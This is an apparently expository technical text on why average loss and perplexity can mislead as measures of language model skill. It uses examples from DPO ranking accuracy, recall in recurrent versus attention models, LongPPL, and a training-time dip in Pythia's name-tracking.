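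The effect also appears when a model has to write out its reasoning, rather than just compare options as in a multiple-choice test. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained open models on worked solutions for 51,200 updates per run. Some runs used many examples once, and others used few examples many times. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

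| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its accuracy with repetition, although its loss on 1,000 held-out solutions kept rising. The gains stopped around when the model had memorized its training examples. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly 100% of its training tokens correctly. For Qwen3-4B, this rule would stop training slightly late, since accuracy peaked when the model predicted 96% of training tokens correctly and then fell steadily.

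Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers. Olmo3-7B models trained for one pass ended only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% for models trained for 32 passes, and a model that never finishes can't give a final answer. The marker that ends an answer is a single token after possibly thousands of others, so it has almost no weight in the mean loss. This can't fully explain a rising loss, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause of the improvement open. For some robot arms, held-out loss also rises while the error in their actions falls.

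### The loss in direct preference optimization

In these cases the loss is a proxy for correctness. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, seems to remove the gap between loss and correctness by training on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model judged better. DPO trains the language model directly on these pairs, while the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to score answers.

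Let m be the log of the probability that the model gives the preferred answer, minus the log of the probability that it gives the rejected one. If m is positive, the model ranks the preferred answer first. Let m_ref be the same difference for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training. The loss on a pair is

loss = −ln σ(β(m − m_ref)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

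The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its reference. At the start of training, m equals m_ref, so every pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. The loss then falls as m rises above m_ref, even if m is still negative.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model favors the rejected answer in a pair by 10 nats, so m_ref is −10. If training reduces that preference to 5 nats, the loss falls by nearly a third, from ln 2 (0.693) to −ln σ(0.5) (0.474), but the model still gives the rejected answer about 148 times the probability of the preferred one.

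Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived the loss at which a ranking becomes correct. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss is at most −ln σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the thresholds vary widely:

| Reference model's preference | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
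|---|---|
| 10 nats for the preferred answer | 1.313 or less |
| None | 0.693 or less |
| 10 nats for the rejected answer | 0.313 or less |
| 50 nats for the rejected answer | 0.007 or less |

A loss of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a correct ranking on some pairs and an incorrect ranking on others. The mean loss over a dataset can fall substantially because the model widens the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

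Large errors are also hard to correct because each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as m rises. The gradient contains the factor σ(−β(m − m_ref)), which starts at 0.5 for every pair. This factor falls to 0.27 by the time training has removed a 10-nat error, which is a modest slowdown. With a 50-nat error, it falls to 0.007 before the ranking changes.

### How often training corrected a ranking

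Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. They tested open models from 2023 and early 2024 on up to 1,000 examples from each of several standard preference datasets. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60%.

The researchers then calculated what perfect training could achieve. If a share p of raters prefers one answer, the ideal result of either DPO or RLHF is

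m = m_ref + (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

With β = 0.1 and 75% agreement, the added term is 11 nats, just enough to reverse a 10-nat error. A 50-nat error would remain even after perfect training with 99% agreement. On one dataset, typical ideal accuracies for four models with about seven billion parameters ranged from 73% to 99%, depending on the model and scoring method. The models themselves reached 40–42% when the researchers compared the answers' total probabilities, and 53–54% when they adjusted for length. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and a longer answer usually has a lower total probability, so scores below 50% don't show that the models had learned the preferences backwards.

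Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, using a dataset of human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected less than 10% of the pairs it had originally misranked. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after the validation loss had begun to rise. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have kept most of the original errors, even on examples the model had trained on.

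Later work explains part of this as a limit of the reference model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the ideal RLHF solution for Llama-3-8B-Instruct would still rank the rejected answer first in 45.5% of pairs. This estimate uses a much weaker preference signal than the example of 75% agreement. The added term averaged 0.20 nats, while the reference model's preferences had a standard deviation of 46.69. Because the correction is so small, 45.5% is close to the share of pairs that the reference model already ranked wrongly. The figure would be smaller if the judgments carried more weight.

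Yang and colleagues also trained deliberately bad reference models on rejected answers and then applied DPO. The share of pairs that had improved but were still wrong rose early in training, and many pairs then stayed just short of a correct ranking. The same happens in the worked example, where the wrong preference shrinks and the loss falls, but the order of the two answers doesn't change.

### Two meanings of accuracy

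The accuracy that developers usually see during DPO training would not reveal this problem. Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a pair as correct if m is greater than m_ref, whatever the sign of m. If training cuts a wrong preference from 10 nats to 5, the pair therefore counts as correct, even though it still counts as wrong under ranking accuracy. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports the same kind of relative accuracy for models trained with DPO in several stages, with 0.5 as the neutral baseline.

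The DPO loss nevertheless tracks relative accuracy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard result to show that if the loss is within ε nats of its lowest possible value, relative accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible. An excess loss of 0.005 nats therefore allows a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points.

DPO may not reach even that lowest value, because it in effect gives each answer a single score and compares the scores. If A beats B by log-odds of 1, and B beats C by 1, then A has to beat C by 2. Human preferences don't always add up like this, and Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't remove the mismatch.

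They also point out that good relative accuracy does not guarantee better answers. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers start with log-probabilities of −100 and −90, and training changes these to −110 and −105. The gap in favor of the rejected answer shrinks from 10 nats to 5, so the loss is again 0.474, but the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists several studies in which DPO failed to make preferred answers more likely. A common remedy is to add the ordinary next-token loss on those answers to the training objective.

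### Rankings and the quality of answers

Chen and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy matters more than relative accuracy, because a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, not from the ratio of those probabilities to a reference model's. But they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model could learn to tell good answers from bad ones in a fixed dataset and still write poorly.

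They tested the connection by generating 500 answers at various points in a DPO run and having GPT-4 compare them with a baseline. Early in training, the model's win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As its weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so a developer could not have told from the loss or the ranking accuracy that the answers were getting worse.

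Yang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to push m above zero on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. On Arena-Hard, where another model judges answers to difficult prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons after this training and 28.9% after ordinary DPO. The advantage was larger when they started from the deliberately bad reference models. But a simpler change, which replaced negative values of m_ref with zero, did much worse than their full method on another benchmark, so training for correct rankings cannot by itself account for the gain.

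Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did nearly the opposite in *FocalPO*, reducing the weight on pairs that the model was getting wrong. The same Llama model then won 34.6% of Arena-Hard comparisons, against 33.1% for their own DPO baseline. Putting more weight on the wrong pairs gave worse results than DPO. But they identify wrong pairs by comparing m with m_ref, so their method reduces the weight on pairs where the model has moved in the wrong direction, which may include pairs it still ranks correctly. These results are therefore not clear evidence against trying to correct rankings.

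The target capability depends on what the model is for. If its probabilities will be used to choose between existing answers, ranking accuracy on new pairs measures that capability directly. A chatbot has to write its own answers, so its developers need to judge samples of them. They need to keep doing this during training, because in Chen and colleagues' experiment the win rate peaked while the test loss was still improving.

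## Recall in long texts and in models without attention

In multiplication or path-finding, researchers know in advance which tokens need the skill. Ordinary text doesn't label these tokens, so researchers must find them before measuring the loss on them. They have done this for associative recall, the ability to repeat a name or fact given earlier in the same text. Suppose an article introduces an engineer called Ilse Vantongeren and mentions her again 800 words later. After the second "Ilse", a model that never saw the name in training can predict "Vantongeren" only by using the earlier mention.

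### Two kinds of memory

Transformers use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. An attention layer stores a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each earlier token i. It turns the current token into a query q and outputs an average of the values, weighted in proportion to exp(q·kᵢ). The exponential magnifies differences, so one close match can take nearly all the weight. If an earlier layer has recorded in each key which token came just before, a query for "the token after Ilse" retrieves "Vantongeren" at any distance. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup, though it can still fail, as the theorem on copying long bit strings showed. Its drawback is that the store of keys and values grows with the text.

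Linear attention drops the exponential, which lets the layer add every pair into a single matrix S of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output Sₜᵀq = Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ

If all the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, a query equal to kⱼ returns exactly vⱼ. But a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so once the text contains more than d pairs, the values start to mix. Newer versions free up memory by letting old entries fade or by overwriting the value stored under a similar key. In a controlled test of this limit in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), the accuracy of a linear-attention model rose with the size of its memory and fell with the number of pairs to recall, while ordinary attention averaged at least 99.9% in every setting.

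### Finding the recall tokens

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured recall on the Pile, a large open collection of text. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention and others used gated convolutions, which need less computation and which other researchers had reported to perform about as well. A convolution mixes earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is, not on its content. The gate then multiplies the result by a quantity computed from the input.

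The researchers labeled a token as a recall token if it met two conditions. It had to complete a pair of consecutive tokens that had already appeared in the same text, so that the model could look it up. The pair also had to occur at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens, which excludes phrases like "of the" that a model could memorize. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives losses in nats for the models with 125 to 169 million parameters.

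| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 | – |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 100% |
| RWKV (gated convolution) | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 100% |
| H3 (gated convolution) | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.53 | 88% |
| Convolution without gates | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.80 | 40% |

The last column comes from the weighted sum. If recall tokens are a share p of the text, their share of the gap between a model and the attention model is

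p × (difference in loss on recall tokens) / (difference in loss on all tokens)

For Hyena, recall tokens contribute 0.064 × (1.61 − 0.77) = 0.054 nats, and the whole gap is 0.052 nats. Their share is slightly above 100% because Hyena did a little better than attention on the other tokens, and Arora and colleagues cap it at 100%. On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention. The paper's figure of 98% for the Hyena model with 358 million parameters looks too high, since the perplexities in the same table imply roughly two-thirds. With that corrected, the average would still be well over half.

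The models' mean losses differed by only 0.05 nats, but on the recall tokens alone, the attention model typically gave the right token a probability of 46%, while Hyena gave it 20%. Making Hyena bigger was an inefficient way to improve its recall. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times its size, trained on five times as much text, had a perplexity of 3.43.

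The labels are rough because they miss recall that doesn't repeat the exact words. After a passage about an iPhone being over someone's budget, a model may predict that they bought an Android phone because it was "cheaper", but the method doesn't count that token as recall. Attributing a share of the gap to recall tokens also doesn't show that a lookup mechanism would close it. To test this, Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a simple gated-convolution model with about 360 million parameters, only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. This closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens, while attention at randomly chosen positions closed none of it.

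### Why earlier tests had missed the weakness

Designers of gated convolutions had tested their models on recall before, and the models had passed. In the usual test, the model read a list of pairs, such as A 4 B 3 C 6, and then had to give the number paired with one of the letters. Each list was followby only one question, always in the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 symbols, which is less than the width of the model (the number of values it keeps for each token).

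Predicting ordinary text requires looking up many earlier tokens in one passage, at irregular distances and with tens of thousands of possible tokens. A convolution's weights are fixed by distance, so it must handle each possible distance separately. In one example from the Pile, a text about the computer game *SubSpace* repeats the name several times. Hyena completed the name correctly when the previous mention was nearby, but only the attention model did so after a gap of more than 1,000 tokens.

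Arora and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with many questions per sequence and 8,192 symbols. Two-layer attention models of width 64 solved it at every length tried, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the number of tokens in the sequence. A model could pass the old test with much less than the target capability because the test left out the features that make recall hard in practice.

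### Recurrent and hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Most newer alternatives to attention are recurrent: they carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. They have nearly caught up with attention on average loss, but not on recall. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained four of them and an ordinary attention model, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labeled tokens in nearly the same way as Zoology. Only 1.7% of the tokens in this text were recall tokens, partly because the source and the tokenizer differed from Zoology's.

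The recurrent models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats worse than the attention model's on recall tokens, but between 0.02 nats better and 0.04 nats worse on the other tokens. The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when a rare word returned after at least 512 tokens, preceded by the same word as before. When a different word preceded it, so there was no exact cue to match, the gap was at most 0.20 nats.

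Recall tokens are so rare that these deficits add at most 0.004 nats to the mean loss. Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the four, had a mean loss about 0.02 nats lower than the attention model's, but its loss on recall tokens was 0.12 nats higher. A developer comparing the two by held-out loss would choose the one with weaker recall.

The difference shows up in behavior only when the prompt quotes the passage. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in some trivia passages and checked whether the models repeated the replacements. Prompted with the original question, the attention model did so 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. Prompted with the four words that came just before the answer in the passage, they did so 73.8% and 60.3% of the time.

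Memory size is only part of the explanation. When the researchers trained a single layer only on recall, with as much memory as one layer of their language models, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token sequence. Yet when their language model built on the same design, DeltaNet, had to reproduce a 4,096-token passage it had already read, it predicted about 50% of the tokens correctly, roughly what it managed without having read the passage. After training on copying, it predicted 99.8% correctly, but its accuracy on text it had not already read fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. So the models can learn recall, but ordinary next-token training rewards recall only weakly.

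A gentler remedy repeated some sentences within the training text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context makes easier to predict. Using both changes for the last fifth of training raised the recurrent models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points and closed the gap with the attention model on distant recall tokens. It also raised perplexity on two standard language tests by an average of 2.0, so a developer selecting by perplexity would have rejected it.

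Many developers now use hybrids, including the recent Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, which keep some attention layers and make the rest recurrent. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), earlier work found that even a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap on recall. In the benchmarks of *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), models with attention throughout still had the highest recall scores and purely recurrent models trailed, but one hybrid beat the standard transformer.

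*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a seven-billion-parameter hybrid model with the transformer Olmo 3. The two are similar, but three-quarters of the hybrid's layers are recurrent. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks in long texts, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when its context was extended by the same method. A different extension method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. In this case, lower loss and better recall went together. But the recurrent layers replaced attention layers that could look back only 4,096 tokens, so the result doesn't show that recurrence beats full attention at recall. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid, 95.8 to 92.8.

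In hybrid models, the attention layers seem to do the exact lookups. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrids read a text, then erased either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent memory before asking a question. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at finding an item in a short list or dictionary when only the attention store was left, but found nothing when only the recurrent memory was left. An instruction to answer in a certain language survived in the recurrent memory and almost disappeared without it. Erasing half of a model's memory might disrupt it in other ways, so the researchers also combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer had the fact from the first text and the language from the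 second.

### Perplexity on long documents

Averaging causes the same problem when developers extend a transformer to longer texts. In 2023, many developers supported claims of very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) by reporting low perplexity on long documents. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that most of this work found that perplexity fell as the context grew, which researchers took as a sign that the model understood the whole document better. However, *Giraffe* (2023) had already found that although perplexity rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could handle at all, below that length it was less sensitive than a retrieval task to declining use of the context. The two measures also ranked the models differently.

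Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, compared three long-context models with Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has a context window of only 4,096 tokens. They measured the loss on 50 books. The long-context models read up to 76,000 tokens at once, while LLaMA2 predicted each token from the 4,000 before it. To test retrieval, the researchers gave the long-context models 3,200 lines with the names of people and their cats, then asked for the name of one person's cat.

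| Model | Tokens it could use | Loss on books (nats) | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARN-7B-128K | up to 76,000 | 1.878 | 6.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4,000 | 1.935 | not tested |
| LongLoRA-7B-100K | up to 76,000 | 2.002 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B-200K | up to 76,000 | 2.069 | 38% |

Hu and colleagues call the loss figures perplexities, but their formula gives mean log losses, which correspond to perplexities of 6.5 to 7.9. LLaMA2 came second using only the previous 4,000 tokens, so a model can predict long books well from local context alone. Among the other models, the one with the lowest loss was by far the worst at retrieval.

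The comparison somewhat favors LLaMA2, which nearly always had a full 4,000 tokens of context, while the long-context models started each 76,000-token stretch with none, as the researchers acknowledge. Yi also uses a different tokenizer, so its loss per token isn't strictly comparable. And three models are too few to support the paper's general claim that perplexity and long-text ability are unrelated. But the YARN result does show that low loss on long documents doesn't guarantee retrieval.

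### LongPPL

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to averaging perplexity over all tokens. They started with LongEval, a retrieval test in which the answer is a number hidden in a long list, so it is clear which tokens need the context. For the two models they examined, perplexity on the answer tokens correlated strongly with accuracy as the prompt grew longer. Perplexity on the rest of the response, stock phrasing such as "the content in line … is", barely correlated with accuracy.

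Their measure, LongPPL, finds similar tokens in ordinary documents. It uses a second, strong model as an evaluator and works in three steps:

1. The evaluator computes the log-probability of each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. The first minus the second is the gain from long context.
2. A token counts as a key token if this gain is more than 2 nats, meaning that its probability rose more than 7.4-fold, and if its log-probability with the full text is above −2, a probability of at least 13.5%.
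3. The model being tested predicts the document as usual, and LongPPL is its perplexity on the key tokens only.

Suppose the full text raises the evaluator's probability for a surname from 0.02 to 0.50. The gain is ln 25 = 3.2 nats, so the surname is a key token. A word that goes from 0.60 to 0.90 gains only 0.4 nats and is not a key token, because nearby text was almost enough to predict it. A word that goes from 0.001 to 0.02 gains 3.0 nats but fails the second condition, because it is still hard to predict with the full text. On LongEval, where the correct labels are known, the gain alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and using both conditions raised this to 98.2%.

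Fang and colleagues then computed both measures for a range of models on 50 long government reports and compared the measures with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. In these reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from long context. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, with lower perplexity going with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
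|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, evaluator Qwen2-72B-Instruct | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, evaluator Llama-3.1-8B | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

On two of the three benchmarks, models with higher ordinary perplexity tended to do slightly better. When perplexity was averaged over only the key tokens, lower perplexity correlated strongly with better performance on all three.

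The researchers also turned the idea into a training loss, LongCE, which gives more weight to tokens that long context helps predict. In the most favorable setting, Llama-2-7B scored 46% on LongEval after 200 steps of fine-tuning on long texts with LongCE, compared with 24% with the ordinary loss. Lindqvist and Orvieto's extra weighting is a variant of LongCE. To save computation, LongCE uses the model being trained to estimate how much each token gains from long context, so a token that the model can't yet look up gets no extra weight, however useful the distant text would be.

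### When to use which measure

LongPPL depends on finding the right tokens. When Fang and colleagues let each model select its own key tokens, the measure could no longer distinguish the models. Selecting tokens by repeated word sequences, which is close to Zoology's method and needs no evaluator, also gave worse results. This suggests that the long-context benchmarks depend on more than exact repetition. An evaluator can also miss key tokens, though, because it never selects a token that it can't predict from distant text, even if a better model could predict it.

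LongPPL also works only on long texts. If a text has fewer than 4,096 tokens, the evaluator's short context is the same as its full context, so no token benefits from extra context and LongPPL has no tokens to average. Ordinary perplexity can still be informative on shorter texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on grade-school mathematics problems with solutions written in 14 different styles, whose average lengths ranged from 9 to 879 tokens. The lower the model's perplexity on a style's solutions before fine-tuning, the more accurate it tended to be after fine-tuning on that style, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

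Ordinary perplexity can still be useful on long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three studies in which it failed to track long-context ability across models, but also cites experiments by Lu and colleagues that support its use. Zoology's results suggest that it can be trusted for comparing models of the same design. As the attention models grew from about 70 to 360 million parameters, their overall perplexity fell from 13.0 to 9.4 and their perplexity on recall tokens fell from 2.41 to 1.98. Both figures also fell as Hyena grew. Perplexity was misleading for comparing models that access earlier text in different ways, as Hyena and the attention models do.

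## Keeping track of names during Pythia's pretraining

The recall tests compared models at the end of training. A model can also lack a skill for part of a training run while its loss keeps falling, but researchers can see this only if they have checkpoints from that period. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of 16 open language models, for studies of this kind. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each has 154 checkpoints. One checkpoint is from before training, ten are from the first 512 steps, and the rest are from every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. At each step, the model trains on about 2.1 million tokens of the Pile, the text collection also used in the Zoology experiments.

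### A choice between two names

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed one skill through these checkpoints. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be Mary. The right answer is the name that has appeared once, and the wrong answer is the name that has appeared twice. Dahiya and Blondin vary the order of the first two names, so a model can't find the answer from its position alone. They then compare the probabilities that the model gives the two names:

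logit difference = ln p(Mary) − ln p(John)

A prompt counts as correct if this difference is positive, so guessing gives 50%.

The 160-million-parameter model (160M) started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, its loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The sample comes from the training corpus, so this is not strictly a held-out loss. But by step 10,000 the model had trained on only about 7% of its training tokens, which probably did not include most of the sample.

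Even the loss on the right name might not have revealed the problem. At step 2,000, the model gave the right name an average probability of 1.2% and the repeated name 2.4%. Since 1.2% is hundreds of times what an untrained model gives any one token, the loss on the right name had almost certainly fallen, but the repeated name's probability had risen more. The test detects this because it compares the two names directly. It doesn't show what the model would write, since in 98.7% of prompts the most likely next token was neither name.

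The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the 160M model from *PolyPythias* (2025), which repeated Pythia's training at five sizes with different random seeds. Three runs changed the overall seed, three changed the order of the data, and three changed the initial weights. Their lowest accuracies ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, with a mean of 27.7%. In the original run, the lowest accuracy with new names and sentence templates was 34.2%. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, accuracy was 2.9%. The table shows results for some other models on the standard kind of prompt.

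| Model | Training step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 2,000 | 29.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 1,000 | 36.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2,000 | 32.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 2,000 | 42.0% |
| OLMo-1B | 1,000 | 43.7% |

Dahiya and Blondin report the loss only for the released 160M model and another 160M model they trained themselves. The loss fell during the dip in both.

### Copying develops before suppression

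Each attention layer contains several heads, which look up earlier tokens independently. The 160M model has 144 heads. Dahiya and Blondin explain the dip by the order in which two kinds of head develop. Some heads copy names from earlier in the sentence, which makes the repeated name more likely. Another head develops later and makes the repeated name less likely.

They first looked for where in the sentence the problem arises. At step 2,000, the average logit difference was −0.75, which favors John by about two to one. When they replaced the model's activations at the second "John" with activations from a sentence that had "Alice" there, the difference rose to +0.20. Random numbers of the same overall size worked almost as well, so the benefit came from disrupting the activations and not from inserting a new name. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference from +3.79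 to −0.33, so the model had come to depend on information that had earlier pushed it toward the wrong name.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced the output of each head in turn and kept the 21 whose replacement shifted the prediction toward the right name. They then tested these heads together on new names and templates. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. Doing the same to 200 comparison sets of heads with similar attention patterns and outputs never raised it by more than 0.06. The evidence is weaker for the model they trained themselves, where the best comparison set had almost as large an effect as the selected heads.

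This shows that the heads cause harm but not that they copy names. To test for copying, the researchers kept the sentence unchanged and replaced only the information that these heads read at the first "John" with information for another name. The score for John fell and the score for the substituted name rose by a similar amount, as expected if the heads copy names.

They identified the suppressing head at the end of training by finding the head whose replacement did the most damage. By then it directed 93% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and its output strongly lowered that name's score. They then traced the head back through earlier checkpoints.

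| Step | Loss on the Pile sample (nats) | Suppressing head's attention to the second "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.73 | 2.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.14 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 2.96 | 84.9% |
| 5,000 | 2.80 | 69.2% |

The loss fell by 0.59 nats during the thousand steps in which accuracy dropped to its lowest point, but by only 0.18 nats during the next thousand, when the suppressing head developed. A developer looking for progress in the loss curve would have picked the first interval, when accuracy was falling.

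This head's increased attention to the repeated name only suggests that it caused the recovery. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final parameters into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%, and the logit difference moved 35% of the way to its final value. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the step-2,000 head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the head wasn't already doing the right computation with too weak an output.

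One head does not account for the whole skill. When the researchers replaced its output in the fully trained 160M model, accuracy was still 78%. In the 410M model, transplanting eight more heads that promote the right name closed 88% of the gap.

The dip also shows a limit of reading information from activations. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the work, found that a linear classifier could tell with 99% accuracy during the dip whether a name was a repeat. The same kind of classifier reached about 89% on an untrained network, so most of its accuracy did not come from training, and the 99% doesn't show that the model had the information and failed to use it. In the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the direction in the activations that best separated repeats from new names. The model's accuracy got worse, so this direction was not the source of the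 wrong answers.

### Why the skill arrives late

In Pythia the skill is only delayed. The dip falls within the first few percent of training, so testing only the final model would not reveal it. The dip matters to developers who stop training early or use early checkpoints to choose between training methods.

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first in Pythia, but they show that an imbalance in the training data can be enough to cause it. They trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. If all three differed, the answer was the last symbol, so 4, 9, 2 gave 2. If the third symbol repeated the first, the answer was the middle one, so 4, 9, 4 gave 9. Between 90% and 98% of the examples followed the copying rule. A model that only copies the last symbol gets all of those right and every exception wrong. Because copying removes most of the loss, training is likely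 to find that rule first. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance.

How often the exception appears in the training data also affects whether the model learns it at all. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and replaced some passages with name sentences. With 5% name sentences, accuracy on unseen names dipped to 45.7% and then rose to 90.3%. Without name sentences, it ended at 28.3%. Two more eight-layer models, trained only on web text for 105,000 and 200,000 steps, stayed near chance throughout. A small model may therefore finish training without the skill that Pythia learned late.

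Accuracy dipped even further on another task. The prompt gives the capitals of two countries, and the model then has to repeat the first capital rather than the one it read most recently. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, and ended at 91.7%.

### Following single tokens through training

Dahiya and Blondin found the dip because they had chosen a skill and built a test for it. Other researchers split the loss into smaller parts to find changes that nobody has thought to test. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's losses:

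ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and t is the training step. The learning time τ is the step at which the loss is halfway through its drop, Δ is the size of the drop, and λ sets how sudden it is. If a token's loss falls from 5 nats to 1, then Δ is 4 and the loss at step τ is 3.

Most of the drop in a token's loss happened in one fairly short period. These drops had similar shapes, but their timing varied widely. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, so the average loss over all tokens fell smoothly. The tokens' learning times and the shape of one typical drop were enough to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell at each point. Tokens in books and general web text tended to be learned earlier than tokens in code and reasoning text. Rare tokens and tokens that required a long stretch of earlier text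 to predict were also learned late.

The timing of these drops can help developers choose training data. Wang and colleagues took a smaller model at step 2,000 and gave more weight to texts with many tokens whose learning times fell between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss then fell 11% faster. They measured the benefit by the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model gained any particular skill sooner.

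This method is better at finding skills that a model learns than skills it lacks. A token whose loss stays high might need a skill that the model doesn't have, or it might be part of a stranger's phone number, which no model could predict. These cases are easier to separate when we know what the loss would be from guessing. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on arithmetic problems with 23 possible answers. Guessing evenly among them gives a loss of ln 23, or 3.14 nats, so if the loss on an answer stays near that value, the model can't work out the answer.

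A temporary setback is also hard to see in the fitted curves. The researchers allowed curves to rise as well as fall, so a rising curve can represent forgetting, but each S-shaped curve moves in only one direction. If the loss on a token rises and then falls, the fit will mostly describe the larger change, whereas the raw losses would show both.

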